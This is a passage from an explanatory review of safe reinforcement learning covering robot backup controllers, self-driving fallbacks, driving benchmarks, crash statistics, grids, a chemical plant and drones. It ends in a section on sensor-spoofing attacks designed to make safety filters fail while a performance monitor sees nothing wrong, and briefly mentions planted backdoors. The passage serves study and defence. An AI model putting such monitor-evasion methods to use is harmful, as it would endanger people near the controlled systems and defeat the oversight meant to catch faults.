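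Removing the bias does not by itself explain the improvement. With only this change, robots fell more often than with the biased method on HalfCheetah (306 falls against 165) and Ant (50,011 against 4,505), and less often only on the Go1 (972 against 2,844). On Ant, imitating successful takeovers was the decisive addition, cutting falls from about 35,500 to 866. In one representative run of each version, the backup prevented a fall in 91% of takeovers with imitation and 70% without it. The learner had apparently come to avoid situations that its weak backup could not handle.

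### Why a mediocre backup can be worse than none

Daneshmand and colleagues studied the quality of the backup on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker. They collected states from which the walker would nearly always fall within about 20 steps if left uncontrolled, and measured how many of these states each backup could recover from. They then trained walkers with different backups but the same rule for when the backup takes over. The steps per fall below are the 8 million training steps divided by the number of falls.

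| Doomed states saved | Falls in training | Steps per fall | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 9,634 | 830 | 636 |
| No backup | 37,954 | 211 | 848 |
| 72% | 120,080 | 67 | 29 |
| 58% | 115,608 | 69 | 30 |

A walker whose backup saves 72% of doomed states still falls often, because it needs saving again and again. If every takeover had these odds, the walker would survive ten in a row 74% of the time with the best backup and 4% of the time with the 72% backup. The learner also has to give up control as soon as it leaves a small region around the upright posture, so it gets little practice correcting its own stumbles. With a poor backup, the walker falls before it has learned to walk, starts again, and soon triggers another takeover. A learner without a backup also falls often, but it can learn from its attempts to stay upright.

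Even with the best backup, the walker earned 25% less reward than with plain PPO, and its reward dropped from 636 to 260 when the researchers switched the backup off. They treat the backup as a permanent part of the system, although the HalfCheetah and Ant learners eventually stopped needing it. They also recommend testing a candidate backup on doomed states before the learner starts training, because the reward a backup earned in its own training did not predict how well it would work.

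### Drawing the region and finding a backup

The designer defines the safe region by hand and can easily make mistakes. The formula for the Go1 gives a metre the same weight as a radian, so once d has grown to 0.2, the body can sink the 8 centimetres that count as a fall without triggering the backup. An early version of the Walker2D region had a similar flaw, and 61% of the falls happened in episodes where the backup never took over. The fix was to rescale height and tilt by how far each was from a fall.

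SafeExplorer also needs a working backup before training starts. *RECREG* (2026) relaxes this requirement by training the backup and the task policy together, but the backup must still be good enough to keep the system safe when started from its initial states.

All of SafeExplorer's results come from simulation. The best evidence from hardware comes from *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), which tested a different method on a robot arm learning to plug in a USB connector. Its backup had learned from 200 recoveries that people performed by remote control. Without a backup, the arm averaged 56 unsafe events, such as pressing too hard, per three-hour training session. The average fell to 35 with a backup that took over when a neural network predicted danger, and to 15 when the backup also took over whenever that prediction was uncertain. With this last version, the finished policy succeeded in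 83% of attempts, compared with 71% without a backup. The method does not guarantee zero unsafe events, and each method had only three sessions, but the result shows that a backup can make learning safer outside simulation.

### When the backup stops the car

Daneshmand and colleagues suggest an emergency stop as a backup for learning to drive, but they have not tested it. Self-driving cars already have a similar fallback, called a minimal risk manoeuvre. When the software can no longer drive safely, the car slows down, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues point out in *When Stopping Fails* (2026) that this approach assumes a car poses less risk when it moves less.

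A stationary car may endanger the traffic behind it. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 105 metres to stop, compared with about 18 metres at 10 m/s. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) therefore consider stopping in a motorway lane much riskier than stopping on the hard shoulder or on a city street. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a car must assess its surroundings before a manoeuvre can count as minimising risk.

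Getting a stopped car moving again is also harder than restarting the simulated robots, which resume their task as soon as they are upright. Under EU rules, the car's own checks, an operator or both must confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Kröger and Brettin found that regulations barely cover what should happen next. A remote operator may have to choose between leaving a faulty car in a motorway lane and moving it, when it might swerve or lose its connection on the way. Kröger and Brettin suggest that cars should perhaps not drive themselves where stopping would leave them in unacceptable danger. Companies sometimes withdraw from difficult roads. Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

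Tandon and colleagues list several stops that caused trouble without a collision. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over in places where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, a stopped car in Austin obstructed an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting. Counting only collisions therefore misses some of the harm a fallback causes. The list leaves out stops that went well, so it can't be used to estimate how often stopping is the wrong choice.

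Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who ended up under a driverless car operated by Cruise. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found that the driverless car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) before stopping. Cruise's recall report to NHTSA said that, in certain circumstances after a collision, its software could try to pull over when the car should have stayed still. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump but not with a person under the car, so choosing the right fallback depends on sensors that may have missed the person or stopped working in the collision.

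## What safe learning has achieved in driving

The software in a self-driving car has to detect what is around the car, predict what other road users will do, plan a path and turn the plan into steering and braking. Researchers apply RL mainly to planning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) says that learning by trial and error suits planning because the car constantly interacts with other traffic. In some designs, the policy only chooses a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and conventional software carries it out. In others, the policy controls steering and acceleration directly.

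RL can also improve a network that has been trained to imitate recorded human driving. Such a network has had little practice in recovering from dangerous situations, because people rarely get into them. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act*, first train a network on human driving, along with a world model that predicts how a map of the surroundings will change if the car follows a given path. They then use RL to adjust only the part of the network that refines candidate paths. A path earns reward for avoiding collisions on the predicted map, staying on the road, making progress, keeping clear of other road users and driving smoothly. The reward formula adds the safety terms to the other terms with weights, so they work like an ordinary crash penalty, although the paper calls them hard constraints.

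Almost all of this training takes place in simulators or on recorded data. Li and colleagues distinguish online RL, in which the controller collects its own experience, from offline RL, in which it learns from a fixed set of recordings. Online RL on public roads would involve real crashes, so it needs a simulator, and the result depends on how realistic the simulator is. Offline RL avoids the risk of exploring, but a policy that drives differently from the people in the recordings soon reaches situations missing from the data, and its estimates of what will happen there can be badly wrong.

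### A highway controller with a built-in filter

Yan and colleagues trained their highway controller in the CARLA simulator. It combines RL with a rule about safe distances. For a vehicle ahead, the rule asks whether the car could still avoid a collision if that vehicle suddenly braked as hard as it could. A similar rule covers vehicles behind. The controller uses the answers twice:

1. The reward at each step is the car's speed as a fraction of its target speed if the relevant gaps are safe, and zero if any is not.
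2. A first network proposes speeding up, holding speed, slowing down or changing lanes. If the distance rule forbids the proposal, a network trained without that action proposes another, and if necessary a third network does the same. If all three proposals fail, the car takes the one remaining action.

There are 11 networks, one for each set of actions that may remain. The second use of the rule is a form of masking, like the shields described earlier, and has the same weakness when no action is safe. If the gaps ahead and behind are both too short and the next lane is occupied, the controller's table still lists holding speed as the safe action.

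Yan and colleagues compared the controller with several others in ordinary traffic and in adversarial traffic, where vehicles in the next lane sometimes cut in abruptly. The "action check" in the table below is an earlier method in which a single network ranks the actions and the car takes the highest-ranked one that passes a safety check. The table gives the percentage of test drives that included a collision.

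| Task | Plain RL | Lagrangian RL | Action check | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 91.4 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Merging | 2.7 | 42.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Exiting | 37.9 | 60.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 95.0 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 7.1 |
| Merging, adversarial | 38.0 | 51.3 | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| Exiting, adversarial | 72.5 | 35.8 | 33.4 | 7.3 |

In ordinary traffic, the simple action check was about as safe as the full method, but the car made less progress. It took its exit in 42% of drives with the action check, compared with 80% with the full method and none with plain or Lagrangian RL. In adversarial traffic, the full method was also much safer.

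Most of that safety came from the filter and the hand-written rules around it. When Yan and colleagues removed the extra networks, and with them the filtering, the collision rate in adversarial two-lane traffic rose from 7.1% to 61.2%. Removing the rules for vehicles straddling two lanes raised it to 62.3%. Removing the distance-based reward, the part that shapes what the policy learns, raised it only to 12.9%.

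On a simulated three-lane road, the car had no collisions in ordinary traffic, where it averaged 7.3 m/s, but it collided in 13.4% of drives in adversarial traffic. Speeds were low for a highway. The car could not exceed 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the surrounding vehicles started at 5 to 6 m/s. The simulator also gave the controller every vehicle's exact position and speed, so the drives did not test whether the car could detect other vehicles.

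Yan and colleagues report no collisions during training on any of the six tasks in the table, including the adversarial ones, yet the finished controller crashed in 5% to 7% of adversarial test drives. This difference is hard to explain. Either the training traffic was less adversarial than the test traffic, or the two figures measure different things.

### Repairing a policy without retraining it

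*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) presents a way to prevent the remaining crashes of a network that drives well most of the time, without disturbing the rest of its driving. The method leaves the original network unchanged and trains a second one that adds corrections to the original's output. The corrections apply only in recoverable states, where the original network would eventually crash but some sequence of corrections can bring the car back to a state that the original network can handle safely (its feasible set).

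In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from a wall, will crash if its policy never brakes harder than 3 m/s². If the correction increases the braking to 6 m/s², then after about one second the car is travelling at 14.1 m/s with 33.3 metres left. The original policy can stop the car from that speed in that distance, so the correction can end. If the car were travelling at 20 m/s only 30 metres from the wall, no correction would prevent the crash, and training on that state would be wasted effort.

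Two networks decide when to intervene. One estimates F, which is near 1 if the original policy will stay safe and near 0 if it won't. The other estimates how quickly the car can return:

$$G(s) = \beta^{T(s)}$$

Here T(s) is the number of steps the car needs to return to the original policy's feasible set, and β is slightly below 1. If the car would reach an unsafe state first, G is zero. Training the corrections to maximise G therefore makes the car return as fast as possible. In use, the corrections start when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and they stop when F rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 keeps the system from switching on and off at every small change in F.

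Guan and Li tested the method in simulation on 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, one of the two collections of real traffic that Keswani and Bhattacharyya used. The original policy collided or left the road in 244 of them. For comparison, Guan and Li also fine-tuned the whole original network with ordinary RL on the same training scenarios.

| | Original policy | RL fine-tuning | Policy editing |
|---|---|---|---|
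| Repaired, out of 244 unsafe scenarios | – | 111 | 117 |
| Still safe, out of 1,464 safe scenarios | – | 871 | 1,451 |
| Unsafe scenarios in total | 244 | 726 | 140 |

Fine-tuning repaired nearly as many failures as policy editing, but it caused 593 new ones, compared with 13 for policy editing. As a result, the fine-tuned car was unsafe three times as often as the original. The paper's abstract gives a 48% reduction in safety incidents for policy editing, but this counts only the share of the 244 failures that it repaired. Counting the 13 new failures, the reduction is 43%.

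The comparison puts RL fine-tuning at a disadvantage. The original policy had failed in every training scenario, and a network trained only on emergencies can easily lose its ability to drive normally. Guan and Li mention existing techniques that limit this effect, such as penalising departures from the original policy, but they compared their method only with fine-tuning that could change every part of the network.

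They also prove that the edited policy never crashes as long as every disturbance leaves the car in a feasible or recoverable state. The proof assumes that F and G are exact and that the car always responds the same way to the same action. The networks only approximate F and G, as the 13 new failures show. The corrections switched on in about 202 (83%) of the originally unsafe scenarios and repaired 117. In the other 85 or so, the system detected the danger and classified the car as recoverable, but the car still failed.

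Whether a repair counts as safe depends on the definition of "unsafe". In one case, a car was approaching a red light at 7.7 m/s when another vehicle pulled out from the side. Under the original policy, the car braked but was still hit. The edited policy made three corrections, lasting about two seconds in total, which sped the car up to 8.2 m/s and took it past the other vehicle with 53 centimetres to spare. Guan and Li counted only collisions and leaving the road as unsafe, so accelerating towards a red light did not count against the repair.

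### Learning from an expert's takeovers

Another way to improve a trained policy is to let an expert take over in dangerous moments and learn from what the expert does. This resembles the backup controllers of the previous section, except that the car eventually drives without the expert. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, call their version self-aware guided exploration (SAGE). A set of world models predicts the chance of a safety violation, ĉ, and how uncertain that prediction is, σ̂. The method combines them into a danger score, which the paper calls "fear":

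$$F = \beta\,\hat{c} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\sigma}$$

The expert takes over when F exceeds a threshold τ, which depends on how badly the world models have predicted recent events:

$$\tau = \tau_{\max} - \rho\,(\tau_{\max} - \tau_{\min})$$

ρ is near 0 when recent predictions were accurate and near 1 when they were poor. If β is 0.5, the predicted chance of a violation is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.5, then F is 0.4. Suppose the threshold τ can range from 0.2 to 0.6. On a familiar road with ρ at 0.2, τ is 0.52, so F is below it and the learner keeps control. The expert takes over on an unfamiliar road with ρ at 0.8, because τ drops to 0.28. The learner then imitates the expert's actions, giving more weight to those it estimates are much better than its own.

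Hu, Huang and colleagues trained cars on 400 scenarios based on Waymo recordings and tested them on 100 others without the expert. They also made adversarial versions of the scenarios in which surrounding vehicles drive more dangerously, for example by cutting in at short range. The table compares SAGE with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm, and with FNI-RL, an earlier safe RL method that also predicts danger.

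| Method | Collisions | Successful drives | Average speed | Collisions, adversarial | Successful drives, adversarial | Average speed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 71.0% | 9.3 m/s | 43.8% | 46.8% | 8.4 m/s |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 83.8% | 8.9 m/s | 29.0% | 63.8% | 8.1 m/s |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 88.4% | 8.8 m/s | 13.2% | 79.6% | 7.9 m/s |

SAGE had less than half as many collisions as SAC and drove only about 5% more slowly, so the improvement did not come from driving very slowly. Part of the advantage may come from the reward, which added points for forward progress and deducted 10 points for leaving the road but only 1 for a collision. If the paper measures progress in metres, hitting another vehicle reduced the reward by only as much as driving one metre less. SAGE also received a separate, much larger penalty for safety violations, which plain SAC did not.

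The expert in these tests was another RL policy that Hu, Huang and colleagues had already trained to convergence. They don't list the expert's collision rate beside the others, so the results don't show whether the learner became better than the expert. To test adaptation, they trained the cars for 1,000 drives on one simulated route and then switched them to a second. The SAGE car's performance dropped less than that of the other cars and recovered faster, but its expert had already been trained on the second route. In practice, a car on an unfamiliar road would need a human or a rule-based controller as its expert.

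### Between the simulator and the road

Hu, Huang and colleagues also tested SAGE on a real vehicle, a small wheeled robot that had to pass through gaps and avoid a moving obstacle indoors. With SAGE, the robot reached its goal in all 80 trials, compared with 47 for SAC and 58 for a conventional path planner. With further training between trials, the robot learned to pass behind the moving obstacle, whereas the expert usually stopped.

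This is real progress on hardware, but it is still far from driving on a road. The 80 trials covered about half a kilometre in total, at roughly 0.4 m/s. A car braking at 6 m/s² would stop in 1.3 centimetres from that speed, compared with 33 metres from 20 m/s. Many mistakes that a slow robot can correct in time would cause a crash on a road.

The task is much harder when the car must rely on its sensors. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic signals using a low-resolution camera image and a laser scanner. The policy chose only the acceleration, while a separate controller steered. When the policy was uncertain during training, it could receive advice from the CARLA simulator's built-in driver, which had access to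 the exact positions of all vehicles.

At the lower of two traffic densities, advice raised the success rate from 67% to 74%, and at the higher density from 55% to 61%. But when the car could use advice for up to 75% of the training steps instead of 50%, success at the lower density fell to 64%, below the 67% it reached without advice. Making the trained car stop whenever its uncertainty was unusually high raised the best result from 74% to 76%, which still left about one attempt in four ending in failure.

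Unrealistic simulated traffic can also make a policy look better or worse than it is. In Guan and Li's red-light example, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the test car did. The side vehicle had originally moved off behind a human-driven car. When the test car arrived later than that car had, the side vehicle still followed its recorded path and hit it, although a real driver might have waited. A policy trained in such traffic can learn to keep up with the recording rather than to avoid collisions. Traffic that reacts can cause the opposite problem if it yields too readily, because the policy can then learn to rely on others to brake.

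### Why collision rates from different papers cannot be ranked

Yan and colleagues' highway controller collided in 13.4% of its adversarial three-lane drives, and the SAGE car collided in 13.2% of its adversarial test scenarios. These similar rates come from very different tests. The highway car received every vehicle's exact position, drove for at most 40 seconds and could not exceed 10 m/s. Each neighbouring vehicle had at most a one-in-nine chance of cutting in. The SAGE car used simulated laser measurements on roads from real recordings, and a program chose traffic that was likely to hit it.

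Studies also define failure differently. Guan and Li count both collisions and leaving the road as failures. Abouelazm and colleagues add timeouts, so a car that waits too long at a junction counts as a failure, just like one that hits another vehicle. With timeouts included, a more cautious policy could have fewer collisions but a higher failure rate.

Studies of reinforcement learning for driving differ widely in how they test their systems and measure performance. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, examined about 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator and found 95 different evaluation metrics. Most of the studies used only a few of CARLA's ready-made towns, especially the two simplest, Town01 and Town02. Many researchers designed their own routes. Some tested on empty roads and others with hundreds of vehicles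 and pedestrians. Time limits ranged from 8 seconds for crossing a junction to 300 seconds for a whole route.

The length of a drive alone can change a collision rate severalfold. If a car crashes once every 10 kilometres on average, about 3% of 300-metre drives will include a crash, compared with 26% of 3-kilometre drives. Collisions per kilometre would be easier to compare, but only if the cars had the same roads, traffic and sensors. Delavari and colleagues note that standard tests such as NoCrash and the CARLA Leaderboard exist for this purpose, but many papers do not use them. Comparisons are most reliable within a single paper, where researchers run every method through the same test, though they have usually spent more effort tuning their own.

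### How far a car must drive without crashing

A record of no crashes says little unless the car has driven a long way. Suppose a car crashes λ times per mile on average, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability that it drives n miles without a crash is then

$$P(\text{no crash}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

The 95% upper limit is the crash rate at which a car would have a 5% chance of driving n miles without a crash. That rate is λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. After 1,000 miles without a crash, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 crashes per 1,000 miles.

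Yan and colleagues tested their controller in ordinary three-lane traffic with 1,000 drives of up to 40 seconds each. At its average speed of 7.3 m/s, it covered at most 182 miles. It had no collisions, but over that distance its true collision rate could still be as high as one every 61 miles, at 95% confidence. Police in the United States record roughly one crash for every 500,000 miles driven. To show with the same confidence that a car does at least as well, its developers would need about 1.5 million miles without a crash, over 8,000 times the distance in this test. The estimate of one every 61 miles also applies only to the kind of traffic tested.

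Deaths are much rarer. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a fleet would need to drive some 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need more than 11 years to cover that distance. If a major software update changed the driving policy during that time, the earlier miles may not reflect how safely the updated cars drive. Someone could also plant a backdoor during training, which is a hidden response to a particular trigger. Even a very long driving record cannot rule out a backdoor if the trigger never appears.

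In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues shortened such tests by using RL to train the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations for the car under test. Ordinary RL struggles with this because almost all driving is uneventful, so the few critical moments have little influence on what the network learns. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together.

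Tests with hostile traffic would normally exaggerate the crash rate. The method corrects for this by weighting each crash by the probability of that traffic behaviour on real roads divided by its probability in the test. In an invented example, real drivers cut in dangerously in 1 out of 10,000 encounters, and the car crashes in 10% of those. Its true crash rate is 1 in 100,000 encounters, so a normal test of 1,000 encounters would almost certainly find no crashes. If the test vehicles cut in dangerously half the time, 1,000 encounters include about 500 dangerous ones and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000, so the 50 crashes count as 0.01 crashes in 1,000 encounters, which equals the true rate of 1 in 100,000.

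Feng, Sun and colleagues tried this with a real automated car on test tracks, adding simulated vehicles to what the car detected. They found that the method could make testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. However, the estimated crash rate is only as accurate as the model of normal traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate in the example is twice the estimate. The method also finds only dangers that the simulated vehicles can create, so it would miss a fault in how the car detects pedestrians at night unless someone built that into the test.

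### The crash record of driverless fleets

Driverless taxis have covered far more distance than any of these research cars. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo employees, covers the company's driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for the kinds of streets on which Waymo operates and for minor crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions.

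These differences are large, and over this distance they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the distance is too short for a reliable comparison of death rates. Even if a fleet had driven 56.7 million miles without a death, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 5 deaths per 100 million miles, over four times the national average. The figures also cover only one company on the roads it chose to serve, mostly city streets. They provide little evidence about freeways, where Waymo later paused its driverless rides.

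Outsiders can partly check a company's list of crashes against official data, because NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. But the federal reports leave out the total distance each fleet has driven, so they don't give a crash rate on their own. Comparisons with human drivers also depend on how researchers adjust the human figures, since people often don't report minor crashes while driverless cars record nearly everything.

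None of this shows how much safe RL contributed, because the crash comparison measures Waymo's whole service. Its cars also rely on detailed maps, several kinds of sensors, remote staff and restrictions on where and when they drive. Any of these could account for a large part of the difference from human drivers, as could the absence of drunk or sleepy driving.

In Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues trained driving policies on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. In simulation, adding RL to imitation reduced failures by over 38% in the hardest scenarios. The method used simple rewards for safe driving, without the safety budget of a CMDP. The study doesn't establish how large a part RL plays in the Waymo cars that carry passengers. To show how much RL contributes, an operator would have to publish crash rates for the same cars on the same roads with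 and without the RL component.

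## Power grids, plants and drones, and attacks on learned controllers

Safety is hard to guarantee in traffic because a car must react within a fraction of a second and no model can predict everything other drivers might do. Power grids and chemical plants change more slowly and follow well-understood physics, so a computer can test an action before carrying it out. Drones react faster than cars but often have no traffic around them.

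| | Power grid | Distillation column | Drone among obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| States to avoid | Unmet demand, cut-off areas, overloaded lines | Wrong liquid level, impure product | Contact with an obstacle |
| Time between decisions | 5 minutes | About 15 minutes for human operators | 0.01 seconds |
| Main safeguard | Simulating the action first | Fixed limits, alarms, automatic shutdowns | Filter based on a CBF |
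| Evidence | Simulation | Over four years of production | Simulation and short test flights |

### Power grids

A power line that carries too much current heats up and may be permanently damaged. If it disconnects, its current shifts to other lines, which may then overload too, and the failures can spread into a blackout. Operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines and generators connect inside a substation, which costs almost nothing. They can also pay power stations to change their output, which is expensive.

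Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with grid operators to build *RL2Grid*, a set of simulated power-grid tasks for RL. The controller must keep a grid running for a month, making a decision every five minutes. One constraint tracks unmet demand and areas cut off from the rest of the grid, and its limit is zero because either event ends the run. A second constraint counts overloaded and disconnected lines. The simulator disconnects any line that stays overloaded for more than two steps, so the controller has about ten minutes to relieve it.

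Standard RL did well only on the smallest grid, which has 14 substations, where PPO kept the power on for 74% of the month on average. Adding a simple rule that made no changes while every line was below 95% of its capacity raised this to 99%. On a grid with 36 substations and random line failures, PPO lasted 6% of the month on its own and 29% with a rule that restored the original connections whenever the lines had capacity to spare. A Lagrangian version of PPO, which adds safety constraints, did poorly even on the smallest grid and overloaded its lines more severely than PPO without constraints. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the whole task too hard to learn.

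Controlling a grid with RL is difficult partly because there are so many possible actions. A substation with seven connections (lines, generators and consumers) has 55 possible switching actions, and a single substation in a larger grid can have over 65,000 configurations. Several researchers therefore combine RL with other methods. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, used a search that looks several steps ahead and concluded that RL also needs rules based on knowledge of the grid. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a neural network to predict which actions risk an overload and narrows the choice to a short list, though specialised methods still did better on a 118-substation grid.

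The slow pace makes a shield practical. A grid controller that decides every five minutes has 3,000 times as long for each decision as a car that decides ten times a second. Physics determines how current divides among the lines, so a simulation can predict the effect of a switching action much better than any model can predict whether a driver will brake. The controller can also test an action against the loss of any single line, whereas nobody could list everything a pedestrian might do. On the smallest grid, which has 20 lines, this takes 21 simulations, one with every line working and one for each line out of service.

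Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield that simulates one step ahead and rejects any action that would overload a line. After a forced line failure on the 14-substation grid, an unshielded policy lasted 50 of 200 steps on average, and a shielded one lasted 158. A shielded two-level controller that chose from a short list of preset actions lasted all 200.

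The average peak load with the shield alone was still 114% of a line's capacity. A line failure can overload other lines before the controller acts, and the shield replaces rejected actions with doing nothing, which doesn't relieve the overload. The shield also looks only one step ahead, so it misses overloads that build up later. On a larger grid, the unshielded policy also lasted all 200 steps, so the shield made no difference to survival there. The results deserve some caution because the paper describes its shield-only version in two incompatible ways and still contains a drafting note about missing charts.

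Another approach is to build the limits into the controller's calculations. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of learned control, describes a power-system controller whose calculations keep every planned voltage within 5% of its nominal value and every generator within its technical range. The real voltages will match the planned ones only if the controller's equations and demand data are correct.

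All these grid results come from simulations. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the gap between the test grids and real ones a significant challenge. According to Marchesini and colleagues, real grids may have hundreds or thousands of substations, and their operators must ensure the grid survives the failure of any single component. The benchmark tests only random failures.

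### A chemical plant that runs on RL

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used an RL controller in production for over four years. It runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

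The company introduced the controller in stages:

1. Engineers trained the policy in a simulator built from plant data and checked its behaviour.
2. For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
3. The policy then controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits. The plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off at any time.

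The second stage was possible because the process is slow enough for a person to review a valve setting every 15 minutes. Human review would not work for steering commands issued ten times a second.

In early 2022, the policy ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specification. Yokogawa (2023), which supplied the software, reports that over about a year of tests the policy used 40% less steam than manual control and had no problems when outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. These figures come from the companies involved, and Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's report.

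The plant shows that a learned controller can work reliably for years, but the plant's safety doesn't depend on a guarantee from RL. ENEOS says the policy was never the only safety barrier. Having other barriers is sensible even after four years without a problem caused by the policy, because by the formula used earlier for crash-free driving, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 problems a year, or one every 16 months. That rate might be acceptable for impure product but not for explosions. The published accounts don't include how often the limits or shutdowns were needed, so they don't show how safe the policy would be without them.

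### Drones

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to fly a drone using images from a depth camera. A CBF filter corrects the policy's commands to keep the drone away from the nearest obstacle the camera can see. The correction takes less than 0.4 milliseconds, so it easily fits into each 10-millisecond control step, in which a drone flying between trees at 7 metres per second covers 7 centimetres.

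In simulation, the drone had to cross eight cluttered areas it had not seen in training. The table gives the share of 400 flights at each speed that reached the goal without a collision.

| Target speed | Policy without filter | Policy with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.8% |
| 5 m/s | 94.0% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.3% | 75.0% |
| 9 m/s | 37.3% | 47.5% |

The filter helped at every speed, but more than half of the flights at 9 m/s still failed. Not every failure was a collision; at 3 m/s, for example, the drone sometimes got stuck behind an obstacle. In a separate simulation with moving obstacles, the drone succeeded in 64% of flights, and most failures involved obstacles approaching from outside the camera's view. The filter's safety proof covers only obstacles that the filter has detected.

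The real flights went better, but they were short. On 15-metre indoor courses, the drone completed every flight at up to 7 m/s on the two easier layouts. On the two most cluttered layouts, it failed in 3 of 20 flights at 7 m/s. It also flew more than 35 metres through a forest at an average of 7 m/s and avoided a slowly moving obstacle in all ten tests.

A fast system can have a strong guarantee if its designers know exactly what it must avoid. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone had to fly a vertical loop without rising above 3 metres. The paper's method kept the drone below this ceiling in every test, while methods that used penalties or a CMDP broke the limit. The ceiling was fixed, and the method had a model of how the drone responds to its controls. Removing the safety layer after training left no safe flights, which shows that the policy relied on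 it.

Proofs for learned drone controllers can also require far more data than anyone collects. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves a limit on constraint violations throughout training and reports collision-free flights by a small real drone. But the proof requires more test runs before each update as the neural network grows. Suppose the network has 10,000 adjustable numbers, each run's gradient estimate lies between −1 and 1 for each of them, the permitted estimation error is 0.1, and the proof may fail in 0.1% of updates. The formula then requires about 35 million runs per update. The paper acknowledges that its practical version does not meet all the proof's assumptions, so the successful flights support the trained policy without confirming the guarantee.

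### When the sensor readings are false

A safety filter can only protect a system in the state that its sensors report. In the earlier car-following example, the filter requires braking at 0.56 m/s² or more when the gap is 40 metres. If an attacker makes the sensors report a gap of 60 metres, the filter lets the car accelerate at 1 m/s². The filter's calculation is still correct, but for a car 20 metres further back than the real one.

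Jiang, Liu and Kong (2024), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied attacks of this kind on trained policies. They use a safety score, ρ, that is positive when the system meets its safety rule and negative when it breaks it. For a rule about keeping away from an obstacle, the score could be the distance to the obstacle minus the required distance. The attacker replaces the true observation s with a false one, s′, to make the next state as unsafe as possible:

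$$\min_{s'}\ \rho_{\text{safe}}(s_{\text{next}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|s' - s\| \le \varepsilon$$

The policy chooses its action based on s′, but the real system responds from s. The limit ε keeps each false reading close to the true one. The false readings must also make the system appear to progress towards its goal at least as well as before, so that a performance monitor detects nothing wrong.

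Their main finding is that attacks aimed at the safety rule cause more violations than attacks that only try to lower the reward. The reward for these policies is the lower of two scores, one for reaching the goal and one for safety. Suppose a car is 20 metres from its destination, which gives it a goal score of −20, and 5 metres outside the danger zone around an obstacle, which gives it a safety score of 5. Its reward is −20. An attacker can lower the reward by steering the car away from its destination without bringing it closer to the obstacle.

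Jiang and colleagues tested four simulated systems, with 500 runs for each attack. The table gives the share of runs with a safety violation at the largest ε they tested. The column for attacks on the reward gives the result for the most successful of three earlier methods.

| System | No attack | Attack on reward | Attack on safety, limited knowledge | Attack on safety, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
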